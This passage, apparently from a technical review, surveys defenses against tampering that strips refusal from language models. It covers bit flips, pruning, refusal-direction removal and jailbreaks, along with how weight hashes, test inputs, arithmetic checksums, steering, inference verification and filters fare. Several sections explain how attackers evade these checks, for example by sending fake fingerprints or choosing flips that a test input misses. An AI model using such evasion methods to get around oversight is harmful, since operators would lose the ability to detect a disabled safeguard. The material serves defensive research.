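| SafeDecoding | Uses a more cautious copy of the model to guide the choice of tokens | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% |
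| Intention Analysis | Tells the model to consider the user's intent before it replies | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% |

Intact models answered 9.4% of the requests on average, so clipping and Intention Analysis both seemed to restore normal refusal. An adaptive attacker then reversed nearly all of that improvement. Intention Analysis went from the best result in the table to the worst, so testing against a fixed attack is little help in choosing a defense.

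Clipping reduces the largest errors by keeping weights within their original range. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 32,768 in a layer whose largest original weight is 0.8, clipping lowers the value to 0.8 and shrinks the error from more than 32,000 to 0.3. It has no effect on wrong values that stay within the original range. Weights stored as 8-bit integers have a similar built-in limit, but it didn't protect the undefended models in Liu and Chen's tests.

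Ranger failed for a related reason. Language models normally produce some very large activations, so the range Ranger permits is wide, and the altered models' activations probably stayed inside it.

Clipping is still worth considering against accidental bit flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays, because they aren't chosen to evade it. It may also do better against a real hardware attack than the 70.2% measured in this test. The adaptive attacker in the test could flip any bit in the model, whereas an attacker with only a few weak memory cells might find no useful flip that keeps the weight within the allowed range. The drawback is that the model has to check every weight before each reply.

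### Rebuilding refusal in more of the network

Pruning studies found that disabling a small set of neurons can stop a model from refusing. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, used this finding to design a training method called ABS-Align. They list the neurons that matter most for refusal, then disable more and more of them while training the rest of the model to refuse without them. Once every neuron on the list is off and training ends, they switch them all back on, so the finished model has both its original means of refusing and whatever it learned during training.

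The training uses preference optimization. For a request x with a preferred reply y₊ (usually a refusal) and a rejected reply y₋, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer than it was in the reference model. The training set had only 1,000 preference pairs, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless requests that sound alarming.

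Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then attacked the trained models with two published pruning methods and by removing the refusal direction. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores on 313 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 (safest) to 1. Each cell gives the score without ABS-Align, then with it. The last column shows the trained models after three times as many rounds of pruning.

| Model | First pruning method | Second pruning method | Refusal direction removed | First method, tripled |
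|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 0.29 |

The third column shows that removing the refusal direction also became much less effective, although the training disabled neurons and never touched that direction. This suggests that the neurons and the direction belong largely to the same mechanism. Ordinary jailbreak prompts also worked less well, although the training data contained none. Their average success across ten types fell from 42–69% to 13–33%.

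Some of the benefit came from extra safety training. In Gemma, the same training with no neurons disabled lowered the score for the first pruning method from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full improvement. Disabling random neurons lowered it to 0.50, and disabling all the safety neurons at once lowered it to 0.38. Both the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule therefore seem to matter, at least in this model.

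Heavy pruning can also lower scores by breaking the model, since StrongREJECT gives no credit for useless answers. The undefended Llama-3.2 3B scored only 0.35 in the fifth round of pruning, although its best answers across all five rounds averaged 0.74. After fifteen rounds, 15% of the neurons in the targeted layers are gone, so part of the apparent resistance in the last column could be due to this damage.

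The tripled pruning is also a rather weak adaptive attack, because it runs the same search for longer. A stronger attacker could remove several refusal directions together or optimize a change for the new model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from their threat model, although it is one of the easiest attacks for anyone who has an open model's weights. They did not test bit flips either.

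The measured side effects were small. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by between −3.7 and +3.0 points, and scores on TruthfulQA rose by 9 to 14 points. The models refused 1% to 4% of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2% to 5% before. These requests came from the same benchmark as the 150 used in training, so the refusal rate may be higher on requests from other sources. The finished model runs as fast as the original because ABS-Align adds no parts to it.

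### Varying how refusals begin

Changing the wording of the training data may be an easier way to spread refusal across more directions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusal depends heavily on one direction partly because refusals in the training data often begin with the same word.

The argument starts from how training changes the last activation h before the model writes its first token. If the target token is r, the gradient of the loss is

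−w_r + Σₖ pₖwₖ,

where wₖ is the vector the model uses to score token k and pₖ is the probability it currently gives that token. Training moves activations against the gradient, so the first term pulls h toward w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pulls toward the same vector.

Labunets measures how concentrated a set of changes is by its stable rank. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give its strength along separate directions, the stable rank is

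(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

A stable rank of 1 means that everything lies along one direction. For a table that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. Eight first tokens used equally often give a stable rank of 8. But if half of the refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 2, however varied the other half are. Adding a few unusual openings to a dataset full of "I'm sorry" would therefore raise the stable rank only slightly.

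Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2 1B. He trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations behind refusal had a higher stable rank, and removing a single refusal direction had less effect. During training, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy with 8 openings and at most 37.5 points in the copy with 16.

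If those rates come from the 40 training questions, the difference is 22 lost refusals against 15, which could plausibly be due to chance. The attacker in this test had only one direction to remove, and Labunets left attacks on several directions for later work. Those should be tested next, because spreading refusal over more directions does little good if an attacker can find and remove them all. He describes varied openings as unlikely to be a complete defense, but they take almost no extra work, so a larger test on real safety data would be worthwhile.

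*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) also changes the refusals, training models on longer ones that describe the topic, decline, and explain why. Removing the refusal direction lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for the original models. The extra text may spread the refusal signal over many tokens, so that one direction no longer carries most of it.

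### Training against simulated tampering

Adversarial training exposes a model to an attack during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024) used this method, removing the refusal direction during part of training so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. Labunets cites the paper's finding that removing this direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make to a model's safety.

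Latent adversarial training is more general, because it searches for a harmful change instead of assuming one. In simplified form, it solves

min over θ, max over δ: L(refusal | h + δ) − L(harmful answer | h + δ),

where θ is the weights, h is the activations and L is the loss, which is high when a reply is unlikely. The inner search looks for a change δ, up to a set size, that makes refusal unlikely and a harmful answer likely. Training then adjusts the weights to reverse that.

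The method can make a model less useful for ordinary tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained four models this way and tested them on twelve kinds of jailbreak prompt. They scored safety from 0 to 100, where 100 means that no reply gave useful harmful content. Llama-3.1 8B's safety score rose from 67.5 to 99.8, but its instruction-following score fell from 84.5% to 17.4%. Qwen2.5 7B's safety score rose from 53.3 to 79.5, and its instruction-following score fell by less than four points. Developers evidently have to check each model for this loss.

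Circuit breakers, a 2024 method, train a model so that its activations on harmful content move far from their original values, which makes the reply break down. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retested this method on Llama-3 8B, along with Deep Refusal, which trains a model specifically to withstand removal of the refusal direction.

| Defense | First pruning method | Second pruning method | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests refused |
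|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 48.3% | 5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 16.1% | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 21.8% | 48% |
| ABS-Align | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 17.8% | 1% |

Circuit breakers made one pruning method much less effective but hardly affected the other. Resistance to one kind of tampering is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another, even when both disable neurons. Deep Refusal did well against every attack but refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The designers of ABS-Align ran this comparison, though they used the other methods' published settings.

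Circuit breakers looked far worse in the tests by Assogba and colleagues. Instruction following fell by 19 points in one Gemma model and 46 in the other, though the Llama and Qwen models lost little or nothing. Fluency fell below 4 on a scale of 100 in three of the four models, but this is weaker evidence of damage because the ratings covered replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are supposed to disrupt.

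Tamper-resistant training is meant to withstand further fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights, an attack that most of these defenses leave out. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) simulated such attacks during training and adjusted the weights to make the safeguards harder to undo. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) later found that small changes to the fine-tuning setup, sometimes no more than a different random seed, could defeat protections that had looked durable. Che and colleagues saw similar results when they fine-tuned models trained to lose dangerous knowledge. Simulated attacks can't cover every combination of training data, learning rate and number of steps that an attacker might use.

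### Steering toward safety

An operator can also leave the weights alone and push the activations toward refusal while the model runs. Assogba and colleagues chose the push from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They compared the features active on the words of a harmful request when it stood alone with those active on the same words inside a jailbreak prompt. They kept the features that the jailbreak shifted consistently and used steering to shift them back:

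z′ = z + α(m ∘ Δ).

Here z holds the feature values, Δ is the average difference between the plain and jailbroken versions, m is 1 for the chosen features and 0 for the rest, α sets the strength, and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. In Llama-3.1 8B, the jailbreaks lowered all 25 top-ranked features, so they seem to work largely by suppressing features that the plain request would activate.

Converting the edited features back into activations is a linear step plus a constant. The whole procedure therefore comes down to adding one fixed vector v to each activation vector h:

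h′ = h + v.

The autoencoder is needed only to find v. Adding v takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per token, compared with one to two milliseconds when the autoencoder has to run each time.

The next table compares steering with a much simpler defense, a few sentences in the prompt that remind the model to behave responsibly. The researchers chose the strongest steering that lowered knowledge, fluency and instruction following by no more than 10 points each. The brackets show the change in instruction following, in percentage points.

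| Model | Safety, no defense | With steering | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 (−9.4) | 60.1 (+2.0) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 (−9.1) | 63.8 (−0.5) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 (−6.8) | 77.3 (+0.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 (−7.4) | 64.1 (+1.8) |

Mild steering improved safety more than the reminder did in three models, but less in Llama. The reminder had almost no side effects. Stronger steering raised safety to about 99 in every model, but instruction following fell to 30% or less, and fluency on harmful requests fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100.

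Steering seems to harm instruction following more than it increases needless refusals. Assogba and colleagues ran each version of the models on 16,072 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. As steering grew stronger, the share of these requests that the models answered fell more slowly than their instruction-following scores. An operator who watched only for needless refusals would therefore underestimate the damage from steering.

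The hardest test used PAIR, a program that rewrites a harmful prompt up to twenty times in response to the model's replies. It lowered the safety scores of undefended models to between 17 and 22. Steering with the 10-point limit raised them to between 25 and 36. Filtering the prompts with OpenAI's moderation service did better in all four models, scoring 36 to 39 without changing the models. PAIR uses no information about the defense, so an attacker who knew about it might lower safety further.

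All of these attacks came through the prompt. Anyone who controls the running model can stop adding the steering vector, so steering does not protect against people who download open weights. It could conceivably help against a memory fault, which would usually leave the steering code running, but that needs testing on models with flipped bits.

### Whether shielding the critical bits is enough

If a few bits do most of the damage, a defender could protect only those, for example by keeping spare copies of them. For accidents, this might work quite well. Each bit in Liu and Chen's random trials had a 0.03% chance of flipping. If every collapse came from a single fatal bit, the number of such bits in a model is roughly

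collapse rate / 0.0003.

This gives about 170 fatal bits for OPT-125M, 110 for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Llama-2-7B. The estimates are crude, especially the last, which is based on a single collapse. But they suggest that a defender who could find a few hundred bits in a model might prevent most accidental collapses.

Attackers can switch to other bits when some are protected. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that shielding up to 100 identified bits still left attack success above 90%. The clipping test suggests the same is true for refusal, because attack success returned to 70% even after clipping removed the flips the attacker would have chosen first.

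How much it helps to shield selected bits depends partly on how many bits the attacker can reach. Shielding 100 of the billions of bits in a model barely limits an attacker who can flip any of them. If the attacker can flip only bits stored in two weak memory cells, the same shielding might remove the only workable option, but the defender would have to know in advance which cells are weak and which weights will be stored there. Error-correcting memory and integrity checks try to protect every weight equally, so the defender doesn't need this information.

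## Detecting tampering and protecting the system around the model

A defender who doesn't know which weights matter for refusal can still check whether any weight has changed. The simplest check compares a short fingerprint of the model in memory with one of the original, which takes little computation. But a model can also stop refusing without any change to its stored weights, so operators need to check the running system and its replies too.

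### Checking the stored weights

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. Flipping a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and finding a change that leaves the string the same is infeasible in practice. The operator hashes a trusted copy of the model once, keeps the result where an attacker can't change it, and compares it with the hash of the copy in use. A checksum, such as the sum of all the stored integers, is simpler and catches most accidental changes, but a plain sum misses errors that cancel out.

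Checking the file when the server loads the model catches a damaged download or a replaced file, but not later changes. The server copies the weights into graphics memory and may run from that copy for weeks. If a bit flips there, the file stays the same, so hashing the file again wouldn't detect the change. The operator has to hash the weights in memory or reload them from a trusted copy on a schedule. Reloading repairs a flipped bit even if nobody has noticed it, but it interrupts the service, and the same weak memory cell can flip again.

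A data-center card that reads its memory at 3.35 TB per second can read a 16 GB model, with eight billion weights of 16 bits each, in

16 GB / 3,350 GB per second ≈ 4.8 milliseconds.

Generating each token for a single user requires reading nearly all the model's weights, so a check adds about as much memory traffic as generating one more token. The check also has to compute the hash. Sending the weights to the host's processor for hashing would be slower, because transferring them over a 64 GB per second link takes a quarter of a second.

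The next table shows the overhead that checking at different intervals would add for a server that sends 20 replies per second. The third column shows the overhead if hashing makes each check take ten times as long.

| Time between checks | Share of time spent reading | If hashing makes a check ten times as long | Replies sent before a check finds a flip, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.48% | 4.8% | about 20 |
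| 1 minute | 0.008% | 0.08% | about 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 0.0001% | 0.001% | about 72,000 |
| Only at loading | None | None | No limit until the next reload |

An accidental bit flip goes unnoticed for half the time between checks on average. An attacker who can predict the checks may tamper with the model just after one, so the operator should plan for the full time between checks. The operator can also hold each reply until the model passes the next check. With checks every second, this would stop nearly all replies from a corrupted model but delay replies by up to a second, which users would notice in a chat service that shows replies word by word.

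Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, argue that longer intervals between checks are safe because Rowhammer is slow. They cite the first attack on graphics cards, which needed about 30 hours per memory bank for one useful flip. That argument is now much weaker because, according to The Next Web, taking over the host took 21.9 hours with the 2025 method and takes 1.1 minutes with the 2026 one. Attackers can also do most of the work in advance. On a card with error correction, Lin and colleagues needed about four days to prepare but under two minutes for the final step. These times are for taking over a computer, and removing a model's refusal behavior might take longer. Even so, an hourly check no longer looks frequent enough on a vulnerable card that several customers share.

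### Test inputs with known answers

To check a model's weights with LM-Fix, the operator runs a fixed test input through the intact model, stops at the first output token and saves the numbers the last layer produces, which take up less than a kilobyte. The server later repeats the run and treats any difference from the saved numbers as a fault.

A changed weight has no visible effect if the activation it multiplies is close to zero. A longer test input gives each weight more activations to multiply, so the error is more likely to show. Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped single bits at random, 500,000 times in each of ten models with 1 billion to about 30 billion weights.

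| Length of test input | Single flips detected, range over ten models | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The running times assume one check per reply of up to 200 tokens. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, but at the recommended length of 200 tokens, the rate was lower for five of the ten models.

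Several flips are easier to detect than one. In the model with the lowest detection rate, a single flip went undetected 8.9% of the time. If detection were independent for each flip, five flips would all go undetected about six times in a million (0.089⁵). In a Llama model with three billion weights, LM-Fix caught every tested version of two published attacks on refusal, which used 5 to 25 flips, but those attacks were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the test input could look for flips that don't change the model's output on it. An operator could make this harder by keeping several test inputs secret and switching between them.

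Tahmasivand and colleagues call the missed bit flips "silent safe" because most were in the least significant bits and perplexity barely changed. The position of the bits is the better reason, since perplexity also barely changes when a model loses its refusals.

They give no false-alarm rate, which matters for a method that treats any difference as a fault. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A server may change the order depending on how many requests it handles at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies, even though the model always chose its most likely token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics card differed from the first.

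Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, repeated 44 operations on one graphics card and got identical bits every time. An operator who runs the test input alone, on fixed hardware and software, might therefore see very few false alarms. The risk of false alarms is higher when the test input runs alongside customers' requests, which LM-Fix also allows. If one check in 10,000 differed for harmless reasons, a server that made 20 checks per second would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes.

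After an alarm, LM-Fix can repair the model without fully reloading it. It finds the rows and columns of each weight matrix whose outputs have changed, then solves linear equations to recover the original values. The extra data for this takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading. That speed helps most on small devices that would otherwise have to download the model again.

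Tahmasivand and colleagues built the method for language models because earlier detectors such as WED and Aspis protected smaller networks, including convolutional image classifiers. They argue that those detectors don't transfer directly, since a language model has far more weights to encode or copy.

### Testing refusal itself

An operator can also send the live system a few harmful requests that the intact model refuses. Coalson and colleagues found that flipping 25 bits in Llama-2 7B raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.3% to 86.8%, so a few requests would be enough to detect the change. Suppose the operator sends ten and raises an alarm if the model answers three or more. At those rates, and if the responses are independent, the test would miss the corrupted model about three times in a million and raise a false alarm about once in 4,000 tests.

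This test would also catch a steering vector, a rewritten system prompt or a swapped model, because it measures the behavior the operator cares about. But it would miss a change that removed refusal for only one subject, unless one of the test requests was on that subject. The requests also have to look like ordinary traffic, or an intruder could make the system treat them differently.

### Checking the arithmetic

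A hash of the weights can't detect a fault that occurs during a calculation and leaves nothing behind in memory. For this, engineers can add a checksum to each matrix multiplication. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) and the weights are

3 4
5 6.

The outputs are 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 and 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16, which add up to 29. Adding up each row of weights first gives 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If a fault turns the 16 into 20, the outputs add up to 33 and the two totals no longer match.

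But if the fault had changed the stored weight from 6 to 8 before the server computed the row sums, the outputs would be 13 and 20, the row sums would be 7 and 13, and both totals would be 33, so the check would miss the error. The check detects a corrupted weight only if the server keeps row sums from the original weights. Khosla tested only errors in the result of the multiplication, so his results don't cover corrupted weights.

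Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the server needs a tolerance. The usual formula for setting it fails in the 16-bit formats that language models use. Khosla instead measured the difference in about 80 million fault-free cases and extrapolated to a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. With this tolerance, the check caught 76% of single-bit flips in the exponent, below the 90% target he had set before collecting any data, and none of 600 in the lowest digits.

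The false-alarm rate is more of a burden than it looks, because a model with 32 blocks of seven linear layers performs 224 of these multiplications for each batch of tokens. With batches of 4,096 tokens, as in Khosla's test, this produces one false alarm per 18 million tokens, or about one every half hour on a server that processes 10,000 tokens per second.

Real faults may be harder to detect than simulated ones. Khosla cites a 2025 study in which a similar check, at higher precision, missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty production machines. Ma and colleagues, who ran the study, attributed the misses to errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding errors.

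### Verifying someone else's computation

Customers who rent access to a model can't hash its weights, so they have to judge from the replies whether the provider ran the model it advertised. This is hard to do just by reading them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that made replies substantially worse for weeks before the company found it.

Their main method has a verifier repeat the computation with a trusted copy. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the noise is identical, and over 98% of the tokens match. When they differ, the verifier computes

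δ = (verifier's top total) − (verifier's total for the provider's token).

If the verifier's totals are 9.1 for "Paris" and 9.0 for "The", and the provider wrote "The", then δ, the gap between the two totals, is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A δ of 5 would be suspicious. The score, averaged over 300 tokens, separated models with 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier can process a finished reply three to five times as fast as the provider wrote it.

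A second method, based on activation fingerprints, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The provider compresses some of the model's activations into a few bytes per token, and the verifier compares these fingerprints with its own. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider can therefore defeat the check by writing any text it likes, running it through the real model and sending the matching fingerprints.

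We can't infer from these results how well either method would detect a few chosen bit flips. Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight, while the flips that removed refusal hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A verifier who samples ordinary requests might see little difference in the tokens. Sampling harmful requests should work much better, because a refusal and an answer differ from the first few words. Replay would also expose steering, as long as the trusted copy runs without the steering vector.

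False alarms limit how often a verifier can act on one result. Karvonen and colleagues report some results with false alarms limited to 1% of batches. At that rate, a verifier checking 1,000 batches a day would have to recheck about ten honest ones. Harmless differences between runs can also hide small changes. A slightly raised sampling temperature in one Qwen model was hard to detect when the honest runs came from two kinds of graphics card.

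Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees but are still too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for Llama-2 7B. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by dividing a computation into chunks and proving only a sample of them. One run of Llama-2 70B took 13.9 hours, including 21 minutes for sealing and proving. Nearly all the rest was spent running the model in a form the proof could use. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

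The run proved 5 of 163 chunks. If the sample is random and a single fault affects only one chunk, the sample has a 5/163 chance, or about 3%, of including that chunk. This kind of sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a provider who cheats throughout than to catch one bad weight in one reply.

### Protection in the hardware

Hardware measures protect different parts of the system, and some of them do nothing for the weights.

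| Measure | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repair of one flipped bit per block and detection of two | Three flips in a block can pass as valid data |
| Error telemetry | Warning of an unusual number of errors | Silent errors, and repair |
| Isolation of host memory | Limits on what the card can reach in the host | The weights on the card |
| A separate card for each customer | No other customer's program beside the model | Untrusted code that the card's own user runs |
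| Confidential computing | Protection from ordinary reads and writes by other software, including the host's | Physical faults, unless the hardware also checks memory for changes |
| Remote attestation | Signed evidence of which hardware and software started | Changes after the measurement |

Error correction only helps if it is on. TechSpot reported in 2025 that newer Nvidia cards with error correction built into the memory chips turn it on automatically, while operators of earlier models should check the setting. Since researchers defeated error correction in 2026, its record of errors has become more useful as a warning of an attack. OSG passes on Nvidia's advice to watch for corrected errors, uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and retired memory rows. The Next Web reports that Lin and colleagues advise treating a spike in corrected errors as an attack in progress.

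On the A6000 with error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 detectable double errors and only one silent error, so an attacker trying for a silent error is likely to cause many visible ones first. But the researchers also found ways to prepare an attack without setting off double errors, and the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. An operator should therefore track how fast the count rises and store the readings elsewhere, instead of checking the total occasionally.

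After a double error, about ten milliseconds pass before the card stops its programs, so a model that writes a token every five milliseconds could produce two more. Nvidia's documentation on GPU memory errors lists newer features that confine an error to the affected program and take bad memory out of use. These features keep a service running, but they don't stop silent errors.

Host-memory isolation makes a takeover harder but does not protect the model's weights, which are in the card's own memory. Lin and colleagues note that Ubuntu systems commonly leave this isolation off by default, and OSG tells administrators to verify that it is on and enforced.

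Using a separate physical card removes the co-tenant, though The Next Web points out that this advice conflicts with renting out shared cards by the hour. Some data-center cards can instead divide their hardware into partitions, but the RTX A6000 and A4000, both vulnerable to the 2026 attack, can't do this.

Confidential computing protects a running program from the rest of the machine, often by encrypting its memory. Access rules alone don't stop Rowhammer, but encryption makes the attack harder to control because a flipped bit in encrypted data typically scrambles a whole block when the processor decrypts it. The hardware also needs a memory integrity check to detect the change. Lin and colleagues list such checks among the defenses that could stop their attack.

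With remote attestation, a chip measures the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the software can't reach. A customer can then confirm that a server started with the expected code and, if the measurement includes the model file, the expected weights. This helps detect an insider who loads a different model. But like hashing a file at load time, it doesn't detect a bit that flips in memory afterward. To detect later faults, the operator would need to repeat the measurement on live memory.

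### Faults that leave the weights intact

Even a perfect check of the weights covers only part of what determines a reply. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) report that faults in serving code or in the records of cached context can disrupt a model's replies, or mix one customer's context into another's, without changing any weight. LM-Fix did not catch the faults in serving code. Steering also leaves the stored weights unchanged, because the added vector exists only in the code and the activations. An operator therefore has to protect the program and its settings along with the model.

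Cached context needs its own check. Many services start every conversation with the same system prompt and save the model's intermediate results for it, so thousands of requests can read one copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, added a hash to each saved block. The server recomputes the hash before reusing a block. If the hash has changed, the server discards the block and computes a new one from the weights.

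The check detected all 120 flips the researchers introduced and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. False alarms should be very rare, because the check compares stored bits and involves no rounding. The model generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check on and 13.69 with it off, so any slowdown was too small to measure. But the test handled one request at a time, on a machine whose two processors share memory. On an ordinary server, each block of about 2.4 MB must be copied to the host, and the overhead grows with the number of requests. A flip that occurs after a block is checked but before it is used can still affect one batch.

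A follow-up by the same researchers, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), measured how often such flips turn correct replies into wrong ones. About 2% of the changed replies to programming problems became wrong, compared with 59% for trivia questions, or 47% if misspelled or reworded answers count as correct.

They also tested refusal, using a system prompt that told the model not to give medical advice. In 12 of 2,670 trials with one kind of flip, the model declined as instructed and then made a medical claim anyway. All 12 involved the same two requests. The effect is small and concerns a rule in the prompt, not refusal learned in training, but a phrase matcher would have counted all 12 replies as refusals. Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that operators should check the cached blocks, because the wrong replies look like ordinary mistakes.

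The maintainers of vLLM, the widely used serving program in these tests, declined the hashing patch in April 2026 because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. In September they confirmed that the fault in cache records was a vulnerability, and the researchers who found it have since tested a proposed fix.

### Filters outside the model

A separate classifier can judge a request before the model receives it, or a reply before the user does. It can keep working after the model's refusal fails because it reads the text and has its own weights. Suppose a corrupted model answers 90% of harmful requests, and the classifier misses 5% of those answers. If the two failures are independent, 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of harmful requests get a harmful answer, but 90% do if the same fault disables both refusal and the classifier.

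The bit-flip experiments provide some indirect evidence that filtering replies can help. Coalson and colleagues counted a reply as harmful when a classifier judged its content harmful, so a filter using that classifier would by definition have flagged every reply they counted. This evidence is partly circular, because the success rate excludes harmful replies that the classifier missed, but it shows that many replies from corrupted models are recognizable as harmful. None of the four defenses in that study was a separate filter on replies. The closest comparison in the steering research used prompts as the attack, and OpenAI's moderation service protected all four models better than mild steering did.

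A filter's independence from the model depends on where it runs and what it reads. A filter on the same card as the model uses the same memory, fails in the same crashes and is exposed to any attacker who can flip bits there. If the filter runs on the same host, an intruder who controls that host can disconnect it. The filter is safer on a separate machine that every reply must pass through and that a different administrator controls.

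Some monitors save money by reading the main model's activations instead of running a second model, but an attacker may have changed those activations. A monitor that looks for the refusal direction would fail if someone had removed that direction. It could work better against bit flips like those in Vicuna-13B, where the direction stayed strong even though the model answered. A strong refusal signal followed by a helpful answer would be a good reason to block the reply, though operators would need to test how often that combination occurs in an intact model.

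An output filter could also warn the operator that refusal has failed. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the filter catches 95% of harmful answers. With the figures for Llama-2 7B, it would catch about one harmful answer from the intact model and 82 from the corrupted one. If it also flags 0.01% of harmless replies by mistake, corrupting the model raises the total number of flagged replies from about 11 to 92, which is easy to notice. If it flags 1% of them, the total rises from about 1,000 to 1,080, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

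A filter with many false alarms may still block harmful answers, but its alarms are weak evidence that the model has been tampered with. Operators may also have made the filter lenient because they expected the model itself to refuse most harmful requests. To find out how much protection remains when refusal fails, they should test the filter on replies from a model whose refusal they have deliberately disabled, then repeat the test after introducing faults into the filter too.
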